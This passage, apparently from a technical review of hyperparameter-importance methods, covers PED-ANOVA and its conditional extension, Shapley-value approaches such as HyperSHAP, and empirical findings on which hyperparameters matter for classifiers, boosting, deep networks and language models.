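On JAHS-Bench-201, the importance percentages began to settle only at about 10,000 configurations, and those from functional ANOVA had not settled by then. A typical log is much smaller. In a log of 200 runs, the best 1% is two runs, the minimum the algorithm accepts.

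### Dependence among good configurations

Restricting the analysis to good configurations also makes the hyperparameters dependent. In the circle example, the loss is x₁² + x₂²/100 inside the circle x₁² + x₂² ≤ 3. Where x₂ is far from zero, only small values of x₁ fit inside the circle. The average loss therefore falls as x₂ moves away from zero, although it would rise slightly if x₁ stayed fixed.

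Watanabe and colleagues calculate main-effect variances of 0.559 for x₁ and 0.0588 for x₂ inside the circle. The total variance is also 0.559, so the shares are about 100% and 10.5%, which add up to more than 110%. The term x₂²/100 accounts for only 0.01% of the total variance by itself, so nearly all of x₂'s share comes from its dependence on x₁.

The ranking is still right in this example, and PED-ANOVA's yes-or-no version gives percentages of 98% and 2%. But a hyperparameter can receive some importance among the best configurations only because its values are associated with another hyperparameter's values. Capping avoids this problem because it keeps the whole box-shaped search space.

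### Conditional hyperparameters

Conditional hyperparameters are missing from some runs, or have a range that depends on another hyperparameter. For example, if a search chooses between neural networks and tree-based models, the number of layers exists only for the networks, and the minimum gain required for a split exists only for the trees. The choice of model is the parent, and the other two hyperparameters are its dependants.

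Ordinary importance measures require a value for every hyperparameter in every run. Analysts often fill in missing values with a default, which can create a spurious effect. Suppose half the runs are trees with a loss of 0, and the other half are networks, split evenly among one to five layers, all with a loss of 1. If the analyst records "three layers" for every tree, five-sixths of the runs with three layers are trees. The average loss for three layers is then 0.17, compared with 1 for every other number of layers, so three layers looks by far the best choice even though the number of layers has no effect on the loss.

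A surrogate that also uses the model type could learn that layers don't matter, though its averages would still include trees with layers.

The other common method drops the runs in which the hyperparameter is missing, so it measures importance only within the hyperparameter's own branch of the search space. If tree-based models are always worse than networks, the split gain may look very important among the tree-based runs even though no setting of it leads to a good result.

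If a hyperparameter is always present but its range depends on a parent hyperparameter, the analyst can treat it as having one wide range that covers every possible range. Its values still depend on the parent, so the parent's effect can be mistaken for the effect of the hyperparameter itself.

### How a parent's importance leaks

Baba and colleagues extended PED-ANOVA to conditional hyperparameters. They divide the runs into regimes, each with one fixed range for the hyperparameter in question. Its absence also counts as a regime. The variance of the marginal then has two parts:

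variance = average variance within regimes + variance between the regimes' averages

The second part comes from switching regimes, which the parent controls. Baba and colleagues prove that if the parent affects membership of the inner group only by selecting the regime, the second part equals the parent's variance. Each dependent hyperparameter is then assigned the parent's variance in addition to its own, so it can never rank below the parent, even when it is absent from every good configuration.

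The simplest test function has a switch c, which is equally likely to be below or above 0.5. Below 0.5, the loss is x, which runs from −5 to −2. Above 0.5, the loss is y, which runs from 2 to 5. Each of x and y exists only in its own branch. If the target is the best half of all configurations, only the switch matters, because that half contains exactly the configurations with x. If the target is the best 10%, x must also be in the lowest fifth of its range.

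With exact densities and all runs as the outer group, the percentages are:

| Target | Variance used | Switch | x | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best 50% | both parts | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Best 50% | within regimes only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best 10% | both parts | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| Best 10% | within regimes only | 11% | 89% | 0% |

If variance both within and between regimes is counted, y gets as much importance as the switch, even among the best 10% of configurations, none of which contain y. Baba and colleagues therefore count only the variance within regimes. The switch is always present with the same range, so it has a single regime and keeps its full variance.

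### The corrected formula

For a conditional hyperparameter, the variance within regimes is

v = (γ′/γ)² Σᵢ (αᵢ²/βᵢ) Dᵢ

where the sum runs over the regimes. Here αᵢ is the fraction of the inner group in regime i, βᵢ is the fraction of the outer group in it, and Dᵢ is the Pearson divergence between the two groups' densities within that regime. When a hyperparameter is absent, it has no values to vary, so Dᵢ is zero. With only one regime, the formula becomes ordinary PED-ANOVA.

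The weights follow from the same argument as before. In regime i, the fraction of outer configurations that belong to the inner group is (γ′/γ)(αᵢ/βᵢ) times the ratio of the densities. The variance of this fraction within the regime therefore has a factor of (αᵢ/βᵢ)², and averaging over regimes multiplies it by βᵢ.

In the test function with the best 10% as the target, x is present in all of the inner group and half of the outer group, so α²/β is 1/0.5 = 2. The density ratio is 5 in the lowest fifth of x's range and 0 elsewhere, so D is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4. The variance from x is therefore 0.01 × 2 × 4 = 0.08. The variance from the switch is 0.01, and the two add up to the total variance of the yes-or-no score, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

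When Baba and colleagues added the divergences without the weights, the importances jumped at the boundaries between regimes. As they loosened the target, y became dominant as soon as the first few configurations with y entered the inner group. The correct weights keep y's importance small at that point because αᵢ is still small.

### Tests of conditional PED-ANOVA

Baba and colleagues drew 1,000 random configurations of each synthetic function and repeated every analysis with ten seeds. Their method gave the expected pattern for the function with the switch. The switch mattered most when the target was about the best half of configurations, while x mattered most for stricter targets and y for looser ones. When the ranges of x and y overlapped, y kept some importance until the target was about the best 20%. This is correct because only 21% of configurations have a loss below −2, the lowest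 value that y can reach.

They compared it with ordinary PED-ANOVA, functional ANOVA and two other measures, after either replacing missing values with the midpoint of the range or dropping the runs that had them. When they dropped runs, PED-ANOVA gave x and y almost identical importance, and functional ANOVA gave all three hyperparameters the same importance. Filling in midpoints made PED-ANOVA's results unstable for loose targets. In another function, the loss was x + y and the switch changed both ranges. Functional ANOVA with one wide range per hyperparameter ranked y above x on this function, although x could change the loss more.

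For a more realistic test, they used YAHPO Gym, a collection of benchmarks that predict the results of training. One benchmark chooses among six learning algorithms, each with its own hyperparameters. For each of six data sets, they measured the correlation between an algorithm's best accuracy and the highest importance of any of its hyperparameters. The average correlation was 0.77 for the new method, 0.64 for PED-ANOVA with filled-in values, and between −0.07 and 0.19 for the rest. On a second benchmark, with four algorithms and four data sets, the new method averaged 0.72 and the next best method 0.37.

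These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, partly because each uses only six or four algorithms. The new formula also builds in some correlation with performance, because it gives zero importance to the hyperparameters of any algorithm missing from the inner group and more weight to those of algorithms that are common there. An algorithm can also perform well without having important hyperparameters, if it works equally well at every setting. The synthetic functions are a better test because one can calculate the right answer.

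The result also depends on how the runs were chosen. When an optimizer picked the configurations for the function with the switch, the switch's importance peaked at about the best 90% of runs instead of the best 50%. The optimizer had put most of its runs in the good branch, so the boundary between the branches came much later in the sorted log. Baba and colleagues consider this desirable because the importance should reflect the runs that were made. But "the best 10%" of two logs can therefore cover very different parts of the same search space.

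Each regime also needs enough runs for a density estimate. In the benchmark with six algorithms, the inner group had 100 of the 1,000 runs, and a weak algorithm may have had only a few of those. If a range changes continuously with the parent, Baba and colleagues advise grouping the possible ranges into a few intervals so that each has enough runs. Computing time is less of a constraint, since their method was faster than all the alternatives at every number of runs they tried, up to 131,072.

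## Shapley values and the gain from tuning

Main-effect shares leave interactions out of a hyperparameter ranking, and total shares count each interaction once for every hyperparameter involved. Shapley values divide each interaction's variance equally among those hyperparameters, so each hyperparameter gets one share and the shares add up to the total variance. Shapley values can also divide other quantities, including the improvement from tuning.

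### Dividing interactions equally

Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. It needs a number v(S), the worth of S, for every subset S of hyperparameters. The part of a subset's worth that its smaller subsets don't account for is its interaction, m(S). With two hyperparameters, and a worth of zero for the empty subset, m₁₂ = v₁₂ − v₁ − v₂. The Shapley value of hyperparameter i is then

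φᵢ = Σ m(S)/|S|, summed over all subsets S that contain i

where |S| is the number of hyperparameters in S.

For variance, the obvious worth of a subset S is the variance of its joint marginal as a share of the total variance. With this choice, m(S) is the variance share that functional ANOVA assigns to S. In the table of six losses, the two hyperparameters split the 35% interaction share equally, so the learning rate gets 47% + 35%/2, or about 65%, and the batch size gets 18% + 35%/2, or about 35%.

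One can also add the hyperparameters in every possible order and average what each contributes. The learning rate adds 47% if it comes first and 82% if it comes second, so its average is again about 65%. The main-effect and total shares each describe how fixing certain hyperparameters affects the variance, but the 65% is only the average of those two shares.

Shapley values also work well when hyperparameters depend on each other, if the worth of S is the variance of average performance given the values in S. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, the two main-effect shares of 75% become Shapley values of 50% each. In the example where the covariance-based shares were 125% and −25%, the Shapley values are 83% and 17%. They can't be negative, because knowing the values of more hyperparameters never reduces the variance explained. But a hyperparameter with no effect can get a positive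 Shapley value if it is correlated with one that matters. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two, it would get 12.5%.

### Four definitions of worth

In *HyperSHAP*, Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) apply Shapley values to four games, each of which defines the worth of a set S of hyperparameters differently. In every game, the hyperparameters outside S stay at their default values.

| Game | Worth of the subset S |
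| --- | --- |
| Ablation | performance when S takes its values from a chosen configuration, such as a tuned one |
| Sensitivity | variance of performance when S varies at random |
| Tunability | best performance that tuning S can reach |
| Optimizer bias | performance that a given optimizer reaches by tuning S, minus the best reachable |

Ablation explains a single result. Earlier ablation methods changed one hyperparameter after another along a path from the default to the tuned configuration, so they could not isolate interactions. Wever and colleagues instead evaluate every subset of hyperparameters.

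Ablation and tunability can assign different importance to the same model's hyperparameters. For a transformer language model, ablation attributed most of a tuned configuration's improvement to the initial learning rate. Tunability assigned equal importance to the learning rate and momentum, with a negative interaction between them. Tuning either one would have brought a similar improvement, and the hyperparameter optimizer happened to change the learning rate.

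To test the optimizer-bias game, Wever and colleagues built two deliberately flawed optimizers. One tuned each hyperparameter separately, and the other could not tune weight decay, the most important hyperparameter on that data set. They compared each optimizer with the best result found by either that optimizer or five random searches of 10,000 configurations each. The first optimizer showed small main effects but clear interactions, and the second showed a negative main effect for weight decay. These results confirm that the game can find known flaws, but they didn't use it to find an unknown flaw in a real optimizer.

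### Random variation around a default

Wever and colleagues write that functional ANOVA implicitly uses the sensitivity game. This is true if the effects of the hyperparameters add up, but not in general, because functional ANOVA averages over the other hyperparameters while the sensitivity game fixes them at their defaults.

In their example, performance is 1 if two yes-or-no settings are both at their defaults and 0 otherwise. If one setting varies at random while the other stays at its default, performance is 1 half the time, so the variance is 1/4. If both vary, performance is 1 a quarter of the time, and the variance falls to 3/16. The interaction is 3/16 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −5/16. In functional ANOVA, by contrast, no variance component can be negative. Here, the two main effects and the interaction are each 1/16.

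Changing the default can even reverse the ranking of the hyperparameters. For the six losses, a default with a low learning rate and a large batch gives the learning rate 56% of the variance and the batch size 44%. With a high learning rate and a small batch as the default, the learning rate gets 47% and the batch size 53%.

### The best result within reach

Tunability replaces variance with improvement. Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl introduced the idea in 2019 as the gain over a default configuration. For the six losses, the reductions in loss are:

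| Default | Tune learning rate | Tune batch size | Tune both | Shapley values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low rate, either batch | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 and 0 |
| Middle rate, either batch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| High rate, small batch | 7 | 6 | 7 | 4 and 3 |
| High rate, large batch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |

The batch size matters only if the default combines a high learning rate with a small batch. In that case, changing either setting recovers most of the lost performance, so the interaction is 7 − 7 − 6 = −6, and each hyperparameter's Shapley value is 3 less than the gain from tuning it alone.

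Subtracting each of the six losses from ten leaves the variance shares unchanged but can change tunability. If the default is a middle learning rate and a large batch, tuning gains nothing in the original table but gains 7 in the mirrored one. The learning rate accounts for 4.5 of that gain and the batch size for 2.5.

Adding a hyperparameter to a subset never lowers the subset's tunability. The new hyperparameter can stay at its default, so every configuration that was reachable before is still reachable, and the maximum over the larger set is at least as high. Shapley values therefore can't be negative, although interactions can be negative, as the table shows.

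### A hyperparameter with many values

Wever and colleagues compare sensitivity and tunability on a problem with two hyperparameters. The first can be 0 or 1, and the second can be any whole number from 0 to m. A configuration scores one point if the first hyperparameter is 1 and another point if the second is m.

A random value of the first is right half the time, so its variance is 1/4. A random value of the second is right with probability 1/(m + 1), so its variance is m/(m + 1)². The effects add up, so the default makes no difference to the sensitivity game here. It does matter for tunability:

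| | First hyperparameter | Second hyperparameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance share, m = 9 | 74% | 26% |
| Variance share, m = 99 | 96% | 4% |
| Tunability, default (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Tunability, default (1, m) | 0 | 0 |

Wever and colleagues argue that the two hyperparameters should get similar scores, since each contributes one point to the best result. That is right for someone who can search thoroughly. But with m = 99, only one in a hundred values of the second hyperparameter is good, and a random search of 20 configurations has an 18% chance of trying it. Tunability measures the gain from perfect tuning, but not how many runs it takes to achieve that gain.

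### How many hyperparameters interact

Wever and colleagues used four collections of benchmarks to find out how many hyperparameters the important interactions involve. For each tunability game, they approximated the worths of all subsets by adding up effects that each involve at most k hyperparameters. They then measured R², the fraction of the variation in worth that this approximation explained, giving the most weight to the smallest and largest subsets.

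The results are averages over 20 randomly chosen data sets for lcbench and rbv2_ranger, and over all available tasks for the other two benchmarks. When effects of up to three hyperparameters were included, R² was close to 1 on every benchmark. There were many higher-order interactions, but they added little.

How surprising this is depends on the number of hyperparameters:

| Benchmark | Models | Hyperparameters | Subsets | Effects up to order 3 |
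| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PD1 | transformers, image classifiers | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| lcbench | neural networks | 7 | 128 | 64 |
| rbv2_ranger | random forests | 8 | 256 | 93 |
| JAHS-Bench-201 | image classifiers | 10 | 1,024 | 176 |

The last column counts the constant as an effect. On PD1, the approximation fits 16 worths with 15 numbers, so a nearly perfect fit is weak evidence. The result for JAHS-Bench-201 is much stronger evidence, although it covers only three data sets. It also concerns gains from tuning, so it doesn't show that high-order interactions contribute little to the variance over the whole search space.

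Some of the high-order interactions are probably artefacts of the search. On one lcbench data set, Wever and colleagues repeated the analysis with between 10 and 100,000 configurations per subset. The results were unstable with up to 1,000 configurations, and high-order interactions shrank as the number grew.

They saw a similar pattern in SMAC, a Bayesian optimizer, when they analysed its surrogate at four points during a run of 6,000 evaluations. After 60 evaluations, the surrogate implied a large effect for the number of layers and many large high-order interactions. By about 1,500 evaluations, batch size also appeared important, and by the end of the run the interactions had shrunk. A surrogate fitted to a small log can therefore show large interactions only because it has too few runs.

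### Choosing which hyperparameters to tune

Tunability should help people decide which hyperparameters to tune on a limited budget. On lcbench, Wever and colleagues found the two most important hyperparameters under each of three measures, functional ANOVA, sensitivity and tunability, and then ran an optimizer on each pair alone. The first version of their paper lists the pairs for nine data sets. The functional ANOVA and tunability pairs differed on all nine and had no hyperparameter in common on two. The searches based on tunability generally reached higher accuracy sooner, though not on every data set.

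This comparison favours tunability because the test measures nearly the same quantity that defines tunability. The final accuracy of a search over two hyperparameters, with the rest at their defaults, approximates that pair's worth in the tunability game.

Choosing the pair with the largest joint gain would be better still. Suppose tuning either A or B alone reduces the loss by 6, tuning both also reduces it by 6, and tuning C always reduces it by a further 2.5. The Shapley values of A, B and C are then 3, 3 and 2.5, so ranking by Shapley value selects A and B, with a joint gain of 6, although A and C would give 8.5. The transformer's learning rate and momentum may be a real example, since they had equal tunability and a negative interaction.

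### Overestimated configurations

Training models to find the worth of one subset of hyperparameters would require a whole hyperparameter search, and seven hyperparameters have 128 subsets. Wever and colleagues therefore used the highest of a surrogate's predictions for 10,000 random configurations. Collections such as lcbench began with real training runs (2,000 configurations per data set), but the games used predictions. The HyperSHAP software accepts any surrogate that fits its interface.

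The configuration with the highest predicted accuracy tends to be one that the surrogate overestimates. Suppose every configuration has a true accuracy of 90%, and the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If the search covers 100 configurations with independent errors, the highest prediction will be about 91.3% on average. With 10,000 configurations, it will be about 91.9%. Tuning then appears to improve accuracy by up to about two points, even though all the configurations are equally accurate. Large overestimates are more likely when tuning larger subsets of hyperparameters, because the search covers more varied configurations.

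The estimated gain from tuning can depend on the type of surrogate. A forest that averages observed scores can't predict a score better than the best run's in its data, but a Gaussian process can.

Wever and colleagues prove that if the surrogate's error is at most ε, each Shapley value is off by at most 2ε, because it averages differences between two worths that are each off by at most ε. Here ε must be the largest error at any configuration the search might reach. A low average error does not bound the error in Shapley values, though it does bound the error in variance shares. Wever and colleagues state the same 2ε limit for interactions, but an interaction of two hyperparameters combines four worths, so its error can reach 4ε.

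Random sampling can also miss the maximum. Suppose good performance requires all ten hyperparameters to be in the best fifth of their ranges, and the default already satisfies this for nine of them. Tuning the tenth alone will succeed. But if all ten vary at random, 10,000 configurations have only a 0.1% chance of including a good one. The estimated tunability would fall when hyperparameters are added, even though the true value can't. Using the best result found for any smaller subset as a lower bound on the estimate for the larger set would prevent this.

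The most direct check is to train the real model at the winning configurations. For seven hyperparameters, nine configurations, each trained with a few seeds, are enough to check the default, the gain from tuning each hyperparameter alone, and the gain from tuning all of them together.

Computing time grows quickly too. The tunability games took about six minutes with seven hyperparameters on lcbench and almost eight and a half hours with ten on JAHS-Bench-201, partly because its surrogate is slower.

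### Surrogates from other data sets

*From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (Garouani and Barhrhouj, 2025) uses Shapley values before any tuning on a new data set. Its system, MetaSHAP, draws on more than nine million past results from 164 data sets and 14 algorithms. It finds the data sets most similar to the new one, fits surrogates to their results and divides each prediction among the hyperparameters. It then uses these shares to select a few hyperparameters and a narrow range for each.

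The experiment compared guided and ordinary Bayesian optimization on six data sets, with 30 evaluations each. Guided search usually found good configurations sooner. On one data set, it exceeded 97% accuracy at the first evaluation, while ordinary search needed about 12. On another, called *cars*, ordinary search overtook it after about 24 evaluations. Guided search used past results as well as Shapley values, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Simply restricting the ranges to those of the best past configurations might have worked just as well.

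### Tabulated runs and several objectives

*Which Hyperparameters Matter?* (Aung, Shin and colleagues, July 2026) avoids surrogates by training every configuration in a coarse grid, with two or three values per hyperparameter, and calculating Shapley values from the results. It defines the worth of a subset of hyperparameters as the variance of their joint marginal, as in functional ANOVA, so it needs no default configuration.

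They also analyse training time as a second objective. A hyperparameter counts as unimportant only if its Shapley value is below a chosen threshold for every objective. They then list the Pareto front, the configurations that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

| Network | Hyperparameters | Configurations | Total training time | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
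| Predicting the motion of two masses on springs | 7 | 288 | 4 hours | R² from near 0 to 0.99 |
| Classifying CIFAR-100 images | 8 | 384 | 7.6 hours | at most about 50% accuracy |
| Predicting income | 7 | 288 | 6.3 hours | about 83–86% accuracy |

For the first two networks, several hyperparameters had little influence on any objective. For the income network, the Shapley values were fairly even, which Aung and colleagues take to mean that the network isn't very sensitive to its hyperparameters. The narrow range of accuracies supports this, but the even Shapley values don't, because they add up to 100% however small the total variance is.

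Seed noise can also make the Shapley values similar, since Aung and colleagues trained each configuration only once. If the accuracies on the income grid were pure noise, each of the five hyperparameters with two values would get 12.8% of the variance on average, and each of the two with three values would get 18.0%. Most of the noise looks like high-order interactions, which the Shapley rule divides equally among the hyperparameters involved.

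The Pareto front probably favors configurations that had a lucky run, because a lucky accuracy helps a configuration get onto the front. Aung and colleagues suggest instead that the front protects against choosing such a configuration. Rerunning the configurations on the front with new seeds would be a better safeguard.

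## What the studies found and how their results were checked

Hutter and colleagues could check their forest for the topic-finding algorithm against the complete grid. They also applied functional ANOVA to much larger search spaces, where they mostly could not compare their results directly with the truth. Later researchers have had the same difficulty and have checked their results in different ways.

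### A test against a complete grid

The forest was trained on 100 of the 288 configurations. Its marginals for the three hyperparameters and its joint marginal for batch size and κ were close to the true ones. This supports the shares of 65% for batch size and 18% for its interaction with κ, although a share also depends on the total variance, which plots of marginals don't test. The case was also easy, because with three hyperparameters and about a third of the grid tested, most untested configurations have a tested neighbour. A second comparison with known results, for a solver called SPARROW, had a similar outcome.

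They also analysed the training time of each configuration, and the ranking changed. κ accounted for 54% of the variance in training time and batch size for 21%. Large batches consistently gave better scores, but training was slow with very small and very large ones, so batches of about 1,000 documents were a good compromise.

### Larger search spaces

For Auto-WEKA's 768 hyperparameters, Hutter and colleagues analysed 25 optimizer logs per data set and averaged the shares:

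| Data set | Runs per log | Type of model | Base classifier | Feature selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yeast | 12,823 | 31% | 4% | 10% |
| KDD09-Appentency | 682 | 41% | 16% | 3% |
| Amazon | 179 | 58% | 18% | 5% |
| MNIST Basic | 129 | 55% | 15% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99 | 53% | 23% | 4% |

The base classifier is the model that a combining method, such as bagging, uses as its building block. As expected, the type of model matters most. The three leading hyperparameters together explain 76 to 81% of the variance in the three smallest logs, but only 45% in the largest. This may be a coincidence, because the data sets differ, but a tree fitted to 99 runs also has too few splits to give many hyperparameters a share of the variance. Nobody could check these figures against the true values, and the optimizer's uneven sampling also affects them.

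Hutter and colleagues also studied seven solvers for hard combinatorial problems, in 16 combinations of solver and problem set. Main effects explained 20% to 88% of the variance, and pairwise interactions explained up to 45%. They found this encouraging because main effects are easier to understand. The lowest total for main effects and pairwise interactions together was 31%, which leaves 69% for higher-order interactions and noise in the trees.

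SPEAR, a solver for logic problems, has a hyperparameter that selects one of 20 rules for choosing the next variable to work on. On problems from hardware verification, this hyperparameter explained 87% of the variance. On problems from software verification, the marginal showed that the best rule was to take variables in the order they were created, and that the reverse order was among the worst. SPEAR's developer hadn't known which order would work better, but he realized from the plot that the program that writes these problems creates the important variables first.

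### Tuning only the important hyperparameters

If the shares are right, tuning only the leading hyperparameters should give most of the benefit. Hutter and colleagues tested this with the optimizer SMAC, tuning three of a neural network's eight hyperparameters and ten of the 76 in the solver CPLEX. The smaller searches gave good results, often faster than the full ones, which shows that the selected hyperparameters could deliver much of the improvement. But the researchers had first run SMAC on the complete search space to find out which hyperparameters to keep, so, as they acknowledge, the experiment doesn't demonstrate a better way to tune with limited computation.

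Wang, Nabney and Golbabaee (2026), in *Importance-Aware Scheduling for High-Dimensional Hyperparameter Optimization*, include the evaluations used to find the important hyperparameters in the total. Their method uses the first 100 of 500 evaluations to estimate importances, then uses more of the remaining 400 to tune the hyperparameters that look important. If a round brings no improvement, it can search the full space again. On artificial functions with 10, 30 or 50 inputs, it did better on average than all the optimizers they compared it with. With five inputs, an ordinary optimizer did better. These functions suit the method because the last input always has a thousandth of the weight of the first.

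Tests on the same functions show that importance is harder to estimate in large search spaces. Wang and colleagues estimated the importances from 500 random configurations for each function and compared them with the known weights. Averaged over five functions, the correlation fell from 0.99 with five inputs to 0.93 with ten, 0.80 with 30 and 0.76 with 50. On the hardest function, which has strong interactions, it was 0.55 with 50 inputs. Their estimator, N-RReliefF, compares each run with its nearest neighbours and isn't functional ANOVA, so the accuracy of functional ANOVA with a random forest might fall at a different rate.

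### Three classifiers on 100 data sets

A hyperparameter's share of the variance on one data set may not apply to another, so Van Rijn and Hutter analysed 100 data sets from OpenML with three kinds of classifier: support vector machines, random forests and Adaboost, which combines many small decision trees. They used 250,195 runs, with at least 150 for each classifier on each data set, which took 3,184 days of processor time in total. They fitted a separate surrogate forest for each data set, calculated the shares, and compared the hyperparameters' average ranks.

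The same few hyperparameters were the most important on most data sets. For support vector machines, they were gamma, which sets how far the influence of each training example reaches, followed by C. With one of the two kernels tested, the interaction between gamma and C mattered more than C alone. For random forests, they were the minimum number of examples per leaf and the number of features considered at each split, although on six data sets the most important choice was whether to train each tree on a resample of the data. For Adaboost, they were the depth of the trees and the learning rate. The method for filling in missing values hardly mattered for any classifier, even on data sets with many missing values.

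They then checked the rankings with new searches:

1. Fix one hyperparameter at a value, and tune all the others by random search.
2. Repeat this for ten values spread evenly over the hyperparameter's range, or for every choice if it is unordered.
3. Average the best accuracies from these searches. The lower the average, the more important the hyperparameter.

Using many values for the fixed hyperparameter matters because an important hyperparameter can look unimportant when it is fixed at a good default, as sometimes happened in van Rijn and Hutter's preliminary experiments.

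The searches largely confirmed the rankings, which is good evidence because the two methods measure different things and can disagree. In the table of six losses, for example, fixing the learning rate at its low, middle and high values and choosing the better batch size each time gives losses of 5, 3 and 4, which average 4. Fixing the batch size and choosing the best learning rate gives 3 both times, the best possible loss. Batch size would therefore have no importance in this test, despite its total share of 53%.

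Both methods depend on the same ranges, though. If half of a hyperparameter's range gives terrible results, its share will be large and its average accuracy in the new searches will be low, even if everyone already knows to avoid that half. The minimum number of examples per leaf may be such a case. It was one of the two most important hyperparameters for random forests, yet small values were nearly always best, so van Rijn and Hutter conclude that it has a good default. They also advise tuning all the hyperparameters when the budget allows.

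### Six classifiers on 200 data sets

*To tune or not to tune?* (Bahmani et al., 2021) extended the analysis to 200 OpenML data sets and six classifiers, with 500 random configurations for each combination.

| Classifier | van Rijn and Hutter | Bahmani and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaboost | tree depth, learning rate | tree depth, learning rate |
| Random forest | examples per leaf, features per split | examples per leaf, features per split |
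| Support vector machine | gamma, C | kernel type, gamma |
| Extra Trees (a more random kind of forest) | – | examples per leaf, features per split |
| Single decision tree | – | features per split, examples per leaf |
| Gradient boosting | – | learning rate, and its interaction with tree depth |

The two studies agree on Adaboost and random forests, which shows that the result holds on more data sets. Their agreement is weaker evidence that it holds for other search spaces, because both studies took their ranges from the same program, Auto-sklearn, and used the same software library.

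The two studies' results for support vector machines probably differ because their search spaces did. Van Rijn and Hutter analysed each kernel separately, so the choice of kernel couldn't account for any of the variance in performance. Bahmani and colleagues included the kernel as a hyperparameter, and it replaced C as one of the two most important.

The learning rate's range, 0.01 to 0.99, may also explain part of the result for gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. The table of ranges lists a logarithmic scale for Adaboost's learning rate but not for gradient boosting's. If the values were uniform on the raw scale, 91% of the configurations had a learning rate above 0.1, compared with 50% on a logarithmic scale. Since Bahmani and colleagues recommend small values, much of the variance may come from learning rates that few people would try.

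### Tree boosting without a dominant hyperparameter

For gradient boosting, Koster and Sigrist instead concluded that no small subset of hyperparameters is safe to tune alone. They analysed eight hyperparameters on 59 data sets, using software based on the same algorithm as LightGBM, a popular boosting program. All eight had a material effect, and for classification the largest importance was only about 1.85 times the smallest.

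The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Bahmani and colleagues | Koster and Sigrist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.001 to 1 |
| Minimum examples per leaf | 1 to 20 | 1 to 1,000 |
| Number of trees | 50 to 500, drawn at random | set by early stopping |
| Choice of runs | uniformly random | optimizers, random search and a grid |
| Surrogate | one per data set | one for all data sets |
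| Importance | share of variance | average absolute SHAP value |

SHAP values use the Shapley rule to give each input a share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. Averaging their absolute values makes the hyperparameters look more equal than variance does, because variance squares the effects. For example, if one of eight hyperparameters has an effect 1.85 times as large as each of the others, and the effects add up and have the same shape, it gets 21% of the total absolute effect and 33% of the variance, which is still far from dominant.

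The ranges probably matter more. A minimum of 1,000 examples per leaf can stop a tree from learning much on a small data set, whereas a minimum of 20 rarely does. Early stopping, which ends training when the validation score stops improving, may also make the learning rate less important, because adding more trees can make up for a low rate. The optimizers also concentrated their runs on good learning rates, so the surrogate was trained on fewer bad ones.

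Fitting a single surrogate to all the data sets can hide effects too. Koster and Sigrist allow each data set its own average loss, but assume that each hyperparameter has the same effect on all of them. If deeper trees help on half the data sets and hurt on the other half, the two effects partly cancel. Koster and Sigrist themselves attribute the difference between their results and van Rijn and Hutter's to a larger set of hyperparameters, a different boosting algorithm and a different importance measure.

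Their tuning results give some independent support. A grid search that varied only four hyperparameters did worse than a random search over seven, although both had 135 trials. But the grid also had only three values for the learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving hyperparameters at their defaults. A better test would run the same optimizer twice with the same number of trials, first on the two or three most important hyperparameters and then on all of them. Calculating variance shares from runs sampled uniformly at random from each set of ranges would show how much of the disagreement comes from the ranges.

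### Deep networks

Hudson, van den Hoogen and Atzmueller (2024), in *Finding One's Bearings in the Hyperparameter Landscape*, studied a convolutional network that detects damaged machine bearings from vibrations. They had results for all 12,960 configurations of seven hyperparameters on each of seven data sets, so their main analysis needed no surrogate. The most important hyperparameters were the number of filters in the first layer, the number in the last three convolutional layers, and the width of the first layer's filters. The widest first-layer filters were often best, but on some data sets narrow ones were better or the width made no difference.

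Earlier work had suggested that wide filters help by removing high-frequency noise. Hudson and colleagues tested this by removing the high frequencies from one data set before training. If the explanation were right, narrow filters should then have done about as well as wide ones. The results led them to reject noise removal as the main reason wide filters help.

*This is SParTA* (2026), a study of a transformer that classifies particle jets, calculates main-effect shares directly from 30 trained configurations. The number of layers accounts for 44% of the variance in the main score, and no other hyperparameter accounts for more than 12.5%. About 27% is due to interactions or is unexplained. Six of the 36 configurations in the complete grid are missing, so the network's width and the size of its feed-forward layers are correlated, and their shares overlap.

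*Leveraging AutoML for Sustainable Deep Learning* (2026) applied functional ANOVA to a version of the image classifier ResNet20 that replaces multiplications with less computationally demanding bit shifts. The settings specific to this design, such as the proportion of the network to convert, ranked among the most important, alongside weight decay and the learning rate. Ordinary networks don't have these settings, so a new architecture needs its own analysis.

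Different importance measures can also disagree on the same runs. *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025) compares three of them for networks that play the video game Doom. On one task, functional ANOVA assigned importances of 41% and 36% to two of the 12 hyperparameters and no more than 4% to any other. PED-ANOVA, applied to the best 10% of runs, picked out different hyperparameters, and so did a measure based on how much each hyperparameter's splits reduce a forest's error. According to the paper, the choice of measure depends on the research objective. Functional ANOVA and PED-ANOVA can be expected to differ, since they cover different parts of the search space.

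### Language models

*Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), a study of pretraining on two languages, shows how strongly the range of settings can affect the result for a language model. It decomposes the loss on Arabic text for a model with 150 million parameters, over a complete grid of seven amounts of Arabic data, five learning rates and five weight decays. The amount of data accounts for 58% of the variance over the whole grid. In the same runs, its share rises to 80% when only the best 15 of the 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay are kept, and to 94 to 96% with the best eight to ten. Someone who already has reasonable settings should therefore focus on the data, but tuning still matters when a good learning rate isn't known.

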